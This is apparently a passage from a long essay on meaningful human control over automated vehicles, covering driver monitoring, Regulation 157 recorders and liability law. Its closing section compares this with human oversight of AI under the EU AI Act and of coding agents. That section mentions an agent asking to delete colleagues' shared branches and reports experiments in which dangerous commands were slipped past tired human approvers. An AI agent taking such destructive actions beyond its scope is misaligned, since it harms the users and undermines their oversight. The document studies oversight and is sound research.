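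A driver monitoring system could correct the failure to notice the driver's state. When a DCAS stops the car because the driver has ignored every warning, it serves her wish to arrive alive, although she is doing nothing to express it. The camera contributes to tracking here by giving the car information it needs, much as a radar does.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also sketch a simple policy for a car that has to choose between conflicting reasons. The car responds to a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one. Among the reasons that remain, it responds to the most proximal. They illustrate this with two invented drivers:

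- Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives home through fog by hand. When she is about to hit a wrecked car, her car steers round it, because she wants to get home safely more than she wants to go straight on.
- John comes across the same wreck and wants to drive past. His car disables the steering wheel and pedals, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to go and help.

Regulation 157 permits a narrow version of Lucy's case by letting an ALKS suppress driver input that is about to cause a collision. John's case is more uncomfortable because, in ordinary speech, he has lost control of his car. According to the theory, people still control it because the car is following a duty to rescue that society has imposed on drivers.

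Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they do not advocate cars like John's, and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. This makes tracking hard to use as an approval test, because two inspectors could agree on everything a car does and still disagree about whether it tracks the relevant reasons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, notes that critics in the weapons debate questioned continuing to use the concept without agreement on its meaning or a clear way to apply it.

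### Tracking while the driver looks away

Suppose a driver is watching a film while an ALKS takes her along the motorway. She wants to reach her exit safely and see the end of the film. Lawmakers want every car to keep its distance, and the system's designers want it to brake smoothly. The car can meet all these aims while she looks at the screen. If it reaches roadworks it cannot handle, it can issue a transition demand, then stop if she does not respond.

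Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase human control. A car needs better software to respond reliably to its driver's general plans than to respond only to the pedals. Calvert adds that designers, regulators and society can exert control by changing how the car works or the rules it follows. For example, an engineer who corrects late braking in a software update influences thousands of journeys.

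Suryana's Delft dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), develops a software layer that evaluates possible paths against human reasons and works alongside the car's existing planning and control software. The layer could weigh a cyclist's safety against a driver's wish to save time, whether or not the driver was looking at the cyclist.

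Conversely, an attentive driver can be in a car that tracks badly. On the Volvo test track, drivers were watching the road when the car kept heading towards a rubbish bag. Nobody wanted the car to hit the bag, but the car did not respond.

Attention matters more at Level 2 because the driver has to make up for what the car misses. Under the theory, the driver is part of the system, so if both she and the car miss a hazard, the whole system fails to track everyone's wish to avoid it.

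### A score for tracing

The Delft project devised a table for assessing the tracing condition, which it calls an evaluation cascade. An assessor rates each person involved on a six-point scale for four aspects:

- A: how far someone exerts operational control
- B: how far a human is involved
- C: how well the person can understand and use the system
- D: how well the person can understand their moral responsibility for it.

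For each aspect, the assessor takes the highest score that anyone achieves. The aspect's critical score is the lower of that figure and the critical score for the aspect before it. A low score therefore carries through to D, whose critical score is the final result. The project's example, a dual-mode car, scored 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for each of the others, so its final score was 2 out of 5.

In this example, a driver in a Level 2 car has her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the road. She has had no training and believes the car will brake for anything, but she accepts that she is responsible for the car. The table gives illustrative scores for her and for an engineer who worked on the system.

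| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Possible evidence about the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 4 | 0 | Wheel and pedal sensors |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 2 | Wheel sensors and a driver-facing camera |
| C: understanding and use of the system | 1 | 5 | Training records, a knowledge test, practice in taking over |
| D: understanding of moral responsibility | 4 | 1 | Asking her, and checking what the manufacturer told her |

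Taken alone, the driver scores 4, 4, 1 and 1, so her final score is 1. A better camera could confirm that she deserves a 5 for involvement, but her final score would still be 1. To raise it, somebody would have to teach her what the car cannot do or redesign the car so that its limits were obvious.

The scoring is also too coarse to use on its own. If the same driver picked up her phone and her score for involvement dropped to 1, her final score would not change, even though she would be in more danger.

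With the engineer added, the highest scores for the four aspects are 4, 4, 5 and 4, which gives a final score of 4. This exposes a bigger problem, because the good scores for understanding and responsibility come from different people. The engineer knows the car's limits and the driver accepts the blame, which is the arrangement Mecacci and Santoni de Sio warn about. The problem did not arise in the project's own example because nobody scored above 2 for understanding. An assessor could avoid it by calculating each person's final score separately and taking the highest, which here would be the driver's 1.

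A camera cannot show what a driver understands. If two drivers are both watching the road with a hand on the wheel, the images will not show which of them knows that the car ignores stationary objects. Behaviour over a longer period may offer hints. Slow responses to reminders helped to identify the drivers who crashed on the Volvo track, so a car might eventually detect some cases of over-trust. But a slow response could also come from tiredness, and it would not show what the driver believes about her responsibility.

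Nobody has clearly taken responsibility for teaching drivers either. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who considered it improper to sell assistance systems when no one is, or feels, responsible for ensuring that buyers understand them. Some examiners doubted that training would work and preferred drivers to learn from experience. That leaves unclear who is responsible for the car while drivers are still learning. The group also urged designers not to make monitoring the automation a driver's key task, although Level 2 requires drivers to do this.

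### Interviews with Tesla drivers

The largest of the Delft studies with real users looks at both conditions. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, used 103 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot and a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD Beta). They analysed 99, leaving out four in German. The video-call interviews lasted 78 minutes on average.

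To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, lane-keeping support and blind-spot monitoring. They checked whether each feature had worked as Tesla described and whether the driver had felt safe or trusted it. Lane-keeping support and blind-spot monitoring met both standards in more than 80% of the relevant remarks.

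Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. They prevented some crashes, but drivers also described cars braking for nothing or failing to react to debris on the road. Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla intended but still didn't do what the driver needed. One driver's car kept to its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked vehicles. Another braked hard for a car that was turning some 200 metres ahead and would easily have cleared the road.

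*User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, found that drivers could feel safe without good tracking. Drivers expressed a feeling of safety in 54 remarks about steering, braking or accelerating, and in 13 of these the car had not done what the driver wanted. One driver felt safe because he kept a foot near the accelerator and could override sudden braking. All 37 remarks about feeling unsafe concerned cases in which the car had not done what the driver wanted. In these interviews, feeling unsafe was therefore a better sign of poor tracking than feeling safe was of good tracking.

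For tracing, Suryana and colleagues asked whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were prepared to intervene and accepted responsibility. Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned keeping one hand on it. Many were more careful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot, which they trusted more on motorways. One driver rested his hands below the steering wheel and jiggled the wheel when a prompt appeared. Drivers who spoke about responsibility generally accepted it, and one expected to "lose in court" if he blamed Autopilot.

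The researchers concluded that neither Tesla system fully met the conditions for meaningful human control. Their findings on responsibility suggest that drivers can accept the blame for what a car does without consistently supervising it. Drivers who were more confident in the system tended to be less prepared to intervene.

The findings on knowledge are harder to interpret. Suryana and colleagues took their criteria from Tesla's instructions and counted keeping both hands on the wheel as part of "knowledge". A driver who jiggles the wheel to silence a prompt probably knows the rule. His behaviour is evidence that he does not follow it, not that he fails to understand when the car might fail. In effect, the study partly used a proxy from driver monitoring to measure a condition that is supposed to go beyond such monitoring.

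The sample also came from online Tesla groups, and Tesla had selected the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores. The participants were probably keener and better informed than most owners. The interview questions were not designed to test the theory, and drivers may have overstated how careful they were.

### Feeling responsible in a simulator

Unlike interviews, an experiment can compare what drivers do with how they feel. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people drove along a rural road in virtual reality. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower traffic, with software doing some of the steering. On every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit him if the driver had not intervened.

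On some runs, the driver and the software steered together, each sensing the other's force through the wheel. On others, the software stopped steering whenever the driver applied enough force, and resumed after she stopped applying it. After each run, participants rated from 1 to 10 how responsible they had felt, whether they had enough control and whether the car had understood them.

The data supported one of the 15 links the researchers had predicted between drivers' behaviour and their ratings. The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. Neither the number of takeovers nor how far drivers departed from the software's path predicted how responsible they felt, although both are tempting to use as signs of responsibility because a car could easily record them.

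Contrary to the prediction, drivers reported more control on runs in which they reacted later to the failure. George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in control. Complacency is another possible explanation, but it fits poorly with the finding that shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher control ratings than the other kind of steering. Whatever the reason, a driver's sense of control would be a poor guide to how quickly she reacts.

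The software followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver, but drivers felt more understood when the steering wheel resisted them less. A car could therefore seem to its driver to be tracking her reasons when it was not.

The experiment had only 24 participants, all aged 23 to 36 and recruited around one university, so it could easily have missed weaker links. The participants had also been told to expect errors, and a single question about feeling responsible cannot cover everything the tracing condition requires. Suryana concludes more firmly from the simulator work in his dissertation that "tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". This conclusion is sound even without the experiment, because tracing depends on what a person understands, and two people can behave identically while understanding different things.

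Some participants felt more responsible because they did not trust the car. In one of the propositions he offered for debate with his dissertation, Suryana claims that drivers will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If he is right, carmakers face a trade-off, because every improvement in comfort and reliability would make drivers feel less responsible.

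### The moral crumple zone

If a driver accepts responsibility without the means to exercise it, a crash puts her in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the term for a situation in which people blame a driver, and may hold her legally liable, for something she could not control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, the human in Elish's comparison absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it.

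Warnings can put a driver in this position. According to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Tesla argued after the 2016 crash that its car had behaved within its limits and had warned the driver several times. He did receive warnings, but that does not show that he understood the system or his own limits as its supervisor. The name "Autopilot" may have encouraged him to overestimate the system. Suryana and colleagues cite research showing that people often blame drivers of partially automated cars disproportionately, even when the system left the drivers little chance to respond.

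Warning records can also be misleading. In the month-long Autopilot study, many silent warnings began when the driver already had a hand on the wheel. A court that saw only a list of those warnings might take them for a history of neglect.

### What the ALKS recorder stores

Regulation 157 requires a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving, mainly to establish whether the ALKS or the driver was driving. It logs when the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, suppresses the driver's input, or begins an emergency or minimum risk manoeuvre. It also logs severe failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and, where relevant, a reason, such as an unavailable driver. The recorder must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of use.

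Imagine that it produces this record of a crash at 130 km/h:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | Transition demand, unplanned event |
| 14:03:15 | System off, driver steering |
| 14:03:18 | Collision |

The record shows that the driver was steering for about three seconds, or 110 metres, before the collision. It does not show that she was reading when the demand came, which she was entitled to do, or that she had not yet checked her mirrors. She crashed eight seconds after the demand, and some of the distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator took longer than that to look at a mirror.

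She also took over sooner than she had to. Except after a severe failure, the ALKS would have kept driving for at least another five seconds before beginning its automatic stop. A driver who responds promptly may therefore take on responsibility before she is ready, while a slower driver leaves the system driving for longer. A separate event data recorder can add details such as speed and braking just before the impact, but not what the driver had understood.

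### German and British law after a transition demand

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to allow drivers to turn their attention away from traffic while a Level 3 system is driving. The person who switches on the system is still legally the driver. She must stay alert enough to take over without undue delay when the car issues a takeover request, or when it should be obvious to her from the circumstances that the system can no longer be used as intended. A driver who ignores a burst tyre because the car has issued no request could therefore still be at fault.

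German law makes it easier for victims to get compensation than to establish who was to blame. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for injuries and damage even when not at fault, and compulsory insurance covers that liability. The driver is also liable unless she can prove that she was not at fault. The car's recorded data is therefore very important, because she may have little else to support her account. The Act requires the car to store the time and place of each change of control, takeover request and technical fault. It normally requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

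Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge" and gives her immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised system is engaged. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for how the system drives. After a transition demand, the user keeps her immunity for a set period. When that period ends, she has a driver's responsibilities again, even if she has not touched the wheel. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

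A British law from 2018 requires the insurer to compensate the victims when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer.

If a driver needed 15 seconds to take over and the car gave her ten, a German court would have to consider whether her delay was blameworthy. In Britain, her immunity would end with the transition period, and she could then be prosecuted for how she drove. She would not automatically be guilty of an offence, because careless driving, for example, requires driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

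The British approach fits the tracing condition better while the car is driving, because it makes a company that knows the system answerable for it. It fits less well once the transition period ends, because responsibility then passes to the user whether or not she has understood the situation.

### The case for prompts and records

Records can also protect drivers. Without one, a driver who says the car never asked her to take over has only her own account to set against the manufacturer's. An ALKS log that contains no transition demand and shows the system still on at impact would support her account and give investigators reason to examine the car. A log that shows a demand two seconds before the crash would also help her, because hardly anyone could have taken over safely in that time.

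Clear prompts may also reduce the confusion that leads to responsibility gaps. One participant in George and colleagues' simulator study felt less responsible when he could intervene but knew that the car might complete the manoeuvre without him. Others disliked having to readjust after abrupt changes of control. The researchers recommend a clear division of authority and signals that show drivers what the car is about to do. Tracing partly depends on drivers knowing their role, and an unmistakable transition demand lets them know when it is about to change.

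This is a good argument for prompts and records, and drivers would probably be worse off without them. But a driver can learn from a prompt that she is responsible and still lack the time or knowledge to act on it. At Level 3, the ten-second minimum and the automatic stop partly solve this problem. At Level 2, the driver is responsible throughout, and she gets no prompt about a hazard the car has missed.

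A fairer record would help investigators judge what the driver could have done. It could include when the hazard first became visible, when the car detected it, how long she had after the first warning, and whether she had completed any training on the system. The list of events that Regulation 157 requires an ALKS to store includes none of these. Storing video of the road and the driver would fill some of the gaps, but it would also create a detailed record of her behaviour that an insurer or a manufacturer could use against her.

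## Measure or precondition: the argument about runtime checks

An insurer who examines the data from a crash may find that the driver's eyes were on the road until the moment of impact. It is tempting to conclude that she was in control of the car. She had passed a runtime check, meaning a test that the car repeats while it is moving, but a pass could bear on control in three ways:

- It may be necessary, so that a driver who does not pass is not in control.
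- It may be evidential, so that a driver who passes is more likely to be in control than one who does not.
- It may be constitutive, so that passing is part of what being in control consists in.

Voting shows how these differ. In many countries people have to register before they can vote. Someone who wears a party badge is more likely to vote, and marking the ballot paper is part of voting.

| Claim | What would show it to be true | What would count against it |
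|---|---|---|
| Necessary | No driver who fails the check can change the outcome | One driver who fails it and can |
| Evidential | In similar situations, drivers who pass avoid more crashes than drivers who fail | Equal crash rates in both groups |
| Constitutive | Removing what the check detects, and changing nothing else, removes some control | What the check detects matters only because it usually comes with something else, such as noticing hazards |

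Passing a driver monitoring check is not strictly necessary for controlling a car. A driver in very dark sunglasses may fail because the camera cannot find her eyes, yet she can still watch the road and brake. The necessary condition has to be looking at the road, and only over a stretch of time rather than at every moment, since a driver who glances at the speedometer for half a second has not lost control.

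Results from the Volvo test track give the evidential claim some support. Drivers there who looked away shortly before the obstacle were about three times as likely to crash. Experiments alone cannot settle the constitutive claim, because it depends on what control is.

### The argument in four steps

The case against treating a pass as a measure of control runs like this:

1. A driver controls what happens only if she is able to change the outcome for the right reasons.
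2. The checks detect posture, gaze and responsiveness.
3. A driver can have all of these and still lack that ability.
4. So the checks establish preconditions of control at most.

Premise 1 comes from philosophical work on moral responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from what the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza call guidance control. A person has guidance control when the process that leads to her action is her own and responds to reasons, meaning that she would recognise a strong reason to act differently, and act on it, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and accept that she ought to go out, but find it extremely difficult to do so. A driver who sees a stationary van and freezes has much the same difficulty acting on a reason she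 recognises.

Even a better camera would record only what a driver is doing now, so it could not measure an ability, which concerns what she would do in circumstances that may never arise. To find out what drivers would do in an emergency, researchers have to put them in one, as they do in simulators and on test tracks.

The words "for the right reasons" also need care. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes motivating reasons, which are the beliefs and desires that move someone to act, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative reason. Veluwenkamp argues that control requires responding to normative reasons.

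This distinction fits the driver who waits for her car to brake for the van. Her belief that it will brake is a motivating reason to wait. The fact that it has not detected the van is a normative reason to brake, but she does not respond to it. Her behaviour is sensible given what she believes, so a camera would detect nothing wrong. Veluwenkamp also points out that a person who oversees a system may lack the information to judge when to intervene, in which case it is inappropriate to hold her responsible for that decision. A Level 2 driver who cannot tell what her car has detected is close to that position.

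Failing to use an ability is different from not having it. A driver who could have braked but didn't was in control, and may deserve blame for that reason. So the fact that people who steer for themselves also miss things doesn't show that premise 1 sets the bar too high.

Premise 2 fairly describes most current checks, but not every check a car could make. A check can involve a small amount of actual driving. The direct control alert in Regulation 171 already requires the driver to take over the steering, and several countries want a car under Regulation 185 to confirm that the user has responded appropriately to the handover.

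A monitor could also use a longer record of the driver's behaviour. Pipkorn and colleagues report that, in the analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. Such a monitor would still rely on gaze, but it might come closer to detecting a habit of supervising.

The Volvo crashes support premise 3 less clearly than one might expect. An analysis cited by Pipkorn and colleagues found that 95% of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and that 77% had not realised that they needed to act, or had realised too late. A driver who does not realise that she has to brake cannot brake in response to that need, so most of these drivers arguably lacked the ability to intervene at that moment. But they were physically able to steer, and a shout from the back seat would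 probably have made them do it. The two drivers who said they had decided not to intervene did have the ability.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a driver is travelling at 110 km/h, watching the road with both hands on the wheel, when a pallet slides off the lorry ahead and lands 30 metres in front of her. She sees the pallet and understands what it means, but she has only one second, too little time to change the outcome by braking or steering. She still passes every check, because her eyes are on the road and her hands are on the wheel.

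This case is the clearest proof of premise 3, but it is a weak objection to driver monitoring, because a driver steering by hand would also have hit the pallet. The driver behind the lorry may have had control earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a drunk driver, who is unfit to drive safely at the time of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. If the driver behind the lorry had set her car to the shortest following distance, she gave up time she later needed. If the manufacturer fixed the distance, the manufacturer is responsible for it.

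Suppose a driver is reading a message when the traffic ahead stops. Her car brakes smoothly and stops two metres behind the next one, as she would have wanted. She was not in control of that outcome, because she would have done nothing if the car had kept going. But the car responded to her wish to arrive safely, which is what tracking requires.

Whether this was more than luck depends on what the car would have done in other circumstances, for example if the obstacle had been a motorcycle or a rubbish bag. In Victor and colleagues' first experiment, the car braked for the obstacle even though one driver was asleep. In their other two, it did not brake. A driver reading a message could not have told from the smooth ride which kind of car she was in. Her case does not refute the four-step argument, because premise 1 is about control by a driver. But it shows that a car can do what people want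 even when its driver fails a gaze check.

A driver who looks up only to silence a warning is harder to deal with. She reads her phone until the warning comes, faces the windscreen for half a second and goes back to reading. Her glance is like an example that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Horowitz and Scharre, in which all a person does is press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They say that being "in the loop" in this way is not enough for control.

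She looks up in response to the warnings rather than the traffic, so she would not look up for a hazard that appeared before the next warning was due. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier with a similar fault. It distinguished photographs of wolves and huskies very well, but it did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a gaze check works as long as drivers who look at the road are also paying attention to it. Warnings weaken that connection because they give drivers another reason to look up.

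Feng makes a related point about cars that talk to their drivers. Software may still predict accurately where a driver looks while its output becomes a weaker indicator of what she understands. Researchers could test how serious this is by comparing how drivers respond to a hazard just after a look the car prompted and just after an unprompted one. If drivers did equally well in both cases, there would be less reason to worry about those who look in order to silence the warning.

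### Whether the conclusion follows

Step 4 does not follow from the premises, which support the more modest conclusion that a passed check does not establish that the driver is in control. If a driver can pass every check and still lack control, passing is not sufficient for control. Passing could still be good evidence of control, and showing that it is a precondition requires a separate argument. A positive pregnancy test, for example, is very good evidence of pregnancy, though it is neither sufficient for pregnancy nor a precondition of it.

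At Level 2, some of what the checks detect is probably a precondition for control. A driver who never looks at the road cannot respond to most of what happens on it. But the checks don't cover other preconditions at all. Santoni de Sio and colleagues count the driver's competence as a necessary condition for meaningful human control, and a driver who has never learned her car's limits may still pass the gaze checks.

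The constitutive claim also has some merit. Perceiving the road is part of how a driver recognises a reason to brake, so attentive looking is more than a precondition like a fastened belt. Since tracking and tracing are matters of degree, attentive looking could itself be a small share of control. But this is true only of looking that can lead to noticing. The camera measures gaze direction, and the driver who looks at the road just to silence the warning points her eyes the same way while gaining very little control.

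### An illustrative calculation

Even an informative check can miss most failures. Suppose that 1,000 drivers using Level 2 assistance each face a conflict, a situation in which they will crash unless they intervene, and that 950 of them pass the gaze check. If 28% of those 950 still fail to respond in time, 266 failures come from drivers who passed the check.

These figures are illustrative. The 28% is the crash rate from the Volvo experiments in which the car did not brake, and the 950 is an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the failure rate and with how many of the 50 drivers who did not pass also fail to respond.

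| Failure rate among the 950 who pass | Failures among them | Their share of all failures if all 50 others fail | Their share of all failures if 25 of the 50 others fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19 | 28% | 43% |
| 10% | 95 | 66% | 79% |
| 16% | 152 | 75% | 86% |
| 28% | 266 | 84% | 91% |

Even if every driver who fails the check crashes, drivers who pass it account for more than half of all crashes once their own crash rate exceeds about 5.3%.

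The check still has some value as evidence. In the bottom row, if all 50 drivers who did not pass the check were to crash, their crash rate would be more than three times that of drivers who passed. Approved drivers account for most crashes because there are 19 times as many of them. This limits the good that warnings can do. If a warning rescued all 50 drivers who did not pass, crashes would fall from 316 to 266, or by 16%.

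Suppose a stricter check flagged every look away in the last few seconds before the conflict, and 1,000 drivers behaved in the same proportions as those in Victor and colleagues' third experiment. The check would flag 283 drivers, including 150 who would crash, and miss another 117 who would crash. The other 133 flagged drivers would have avoided a crash, and on an ordinary trip the check would flag every glance at the speedometer. Nobody knows the failure rate on real roads, where hazards vary far more than they did on the track.

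### The check as part of a loop

The best reply to all this is that the check does not work in isolation. A car monitors the driver, warns her if something seems wrong, and stops if she does not respond. These steps form a loop, so the check can be part of a well-controlled system even if it measures very little.

*Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on designing AI systems, compares tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the room's temperature. Driver monitoring is more like a thermostat. A simple thermostat only has to register whether the room is above or below 19 degrees. This measures temperature poorly, but the room stays comfortable because the heating responds to it.

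Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's account of the 2016 Tesla crash supports this reply. They describe a "control gap", in which the driver no longer steers and brakes to pursue his own aims, and the car is not designed to pursue them reliably for him. A car can close part of that gap by stopping when it detects that the driver is unresponsive. It can also do so by braking earlier for a distracted driver, which Euro NCAP now rewards. In that sense, the constitutive claim is true of the whole system's control, but not of the driver's.

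The reply works well for a driver who is asleep, but it does not help the 266 drivers in the calculation, who passed the check and so never set off a warning or a stop. To help them, the car would have to detect the hazard itself, or detect that the driver was wrongly relying on the car.

### Reducing risk without measuring control

A regulator could accept the whole argument and still see no reason to change the requirements. Regulators want fewer crashes, and UNECE does not present driver monitoring as a measure of control. A reminder that gets people to put their phones down may save lives even if the monitoring behind it does not measure control.

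Regulators could hardly require a direct measure of meaningful human control anyway, because no established one exists. George and colleagues note that earlier researchers judged it indirectly, from crash investigations or interviews with drivers. In their own simulator study, drivers' sense of having sufficient control was not related to any of the five driving measures in the way the researchers had predicted, including how close in time the car came to hitting the motorcyclist.

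This is a good defence of the rules, but if their purpose is to reduce risk, crash data should decide whether a check is worth having, and those data are still inconclusive. The defence also limits what anyone can infer, after a crash, from the fact that the driver had passed the check. In the illustrative calculation, each of the 266 failures would come with evidence that the driver had been looking at the road. A manufacturer that defends its monitor as a way of reducing risk cannot fairly use that evidence as proof that the driver was in control.

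### Control from outside the driving seat

At Level 3, passing a check may not even be a precondition of control. The regulation allows a driver to watch a film while an ALKS drives, although she would fail any gaze test while watching.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) separates control as "hands on the wheel" from control by design. In the hands-on group, a human is responsible for intervening, as the driver, as a safety driver or from a remote control room. Under control by design, the system drives, and the requirements include software testing, compliance with the law, a data recorder and a valid driving licence, but not a driver watching the road.

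Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise accept that the reasons a system follows may be those of designers, programmers or legislators. They add that people can gain control by changing the surroundings, for example by creating a separate lane for automated vehicles that cannot safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists. Limiting an ALKS to motorways and similar roads has much the same effect.

If the driver falls asleep and the car stops safely, the car has done what its designers and the regulators intended. Their control did not depend on her being available, although her own control after a handover does.

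However, designers and authorities do not have control just because a procedure gives them a role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that autonomous weapons can remain under human control if commanders follow targeting procedures such as NATO's, even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. They agree that the person in control need not be close to the event, but reply that commanders must also understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and recognise that they are responsible for it.

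The same applies to vehicle approval. An authority may accept a manufacturer's evidence for its availability check without knowing how often the check classifies a sleeping driver as available. Paragraph 6.1 of Regulation 157 sets no limit on that error, so the authority would have followed the procedure correctly. But it would not understand the system well enough to claim much control over it.

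## Human oversight of AI systems: what carries over

An organisation that uses AI can also follow a procedure for human control without anyone understanding the system. For example, it can assign a reviewer who just clicks "approve". The European Union's AI Act tries to prevent this for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

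### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, lists five things an overseer must be able to do. The table's second and third columns cover how far software could check each one while the overseer works.

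| The overseer must be able to | What software could check | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Whether the monitoring page is open | Whether she would recognise an anomaly |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | How often and how fast she accepts the output | Whether she accepts it because it is right |
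| Interpret the output correctly | Her answers to questions about it | Whether she would understand the next output |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Whether the controls work and how often she uses them | Whether she would use them when she should |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Whether the stop function works | Whether she would notice the need to stop |

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. A log can record that two people confirmed the match, but not whether the second person looked at the faces or only at the first person's answer.

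Article 14 requires that overseers be "enabled" to do the five things, but it does not require any of these runtime checks. Regulation 171, by contrast, makes the car check its driver throughout the trip. A provider could perhaps comply with Article 14 by supplying clear instructions, a readable display and a working stop button, even if the overseer then ignored all three. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also criticise the Act for unevenly dividing responsibility for reducing automation bias between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

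The article was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a week before that date an amending regulation postponed it. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. One reason was that technical standards were late, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text. Those writing the standards therefore have more time to decide how a provider should show that oversight works.

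### From driver to reviewer

An ordinary coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, would not normally count as high-risk, but much of the recent evidence on how people oversee AI comes from such agents. In the most basic arrangement, the agent pauses before each command until the developer approves it.

| Driver | Developer reviewing an agent | Can software log it? |
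|---|---|---|
| Available: in the seat and responsive | Someone is assigned and logged in | Yes |
| Engaged: hands on the wheel, eyes on the road | The page is open and she presses a button | Yes |
| Aware of the situation | She understands what the command will do | Only by testing her |
| Ready: able to take over in time | She can refuse, stop or undo the action before it does harm | Partly |

Suppose a developer asks an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same software. Some are on her own computer, and others are on a server she shares with colleagues. The agent finds branches on the server whose names match a pattern and asks to delete them. This is her 60th approval prompt of the afternoon. She sees the word "delete", remembers asking for something like that, and approves within two seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes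 an incident with this request and attempted deletion, but the tired developer is imaginary.

The developer would pass every check that is easy to log, since she was at her desk with the page open and pressed the button herself. The agent was waiting for her, so she had as much time as she wanted, but she did not understand that she was deleting her colleagues' work. A driver, by contrast, may understand a hazard but have too little time to avoid it.

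Reading the prompt more carefully does not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script to make an informed decision. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 incident reports in that study. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports fell into both groups.

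Developers who oversee AI agents also do more than approve commands. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. A developer who approves every command may have confined the agent to a copy of the project where it can do little damage. She would be wrongly rated a poor overseer if the check measured how carefully she reads approval prompts.

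### Approvals and interruptions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). This rate is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were fine. Testing whether users are paying attention requires knowing which requests they should refuse.

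Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which Anthropic offers as a substitute for human approval, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

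Anthropic published these results to justify making the classifier the default in a product it sells. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. People would presumably be more careful with their own projects, but they would have to be much more careful to close a gap this large.

Users' behaviour over many sessions is more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code outside an experiment. Newer users let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is the work the agent does before it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

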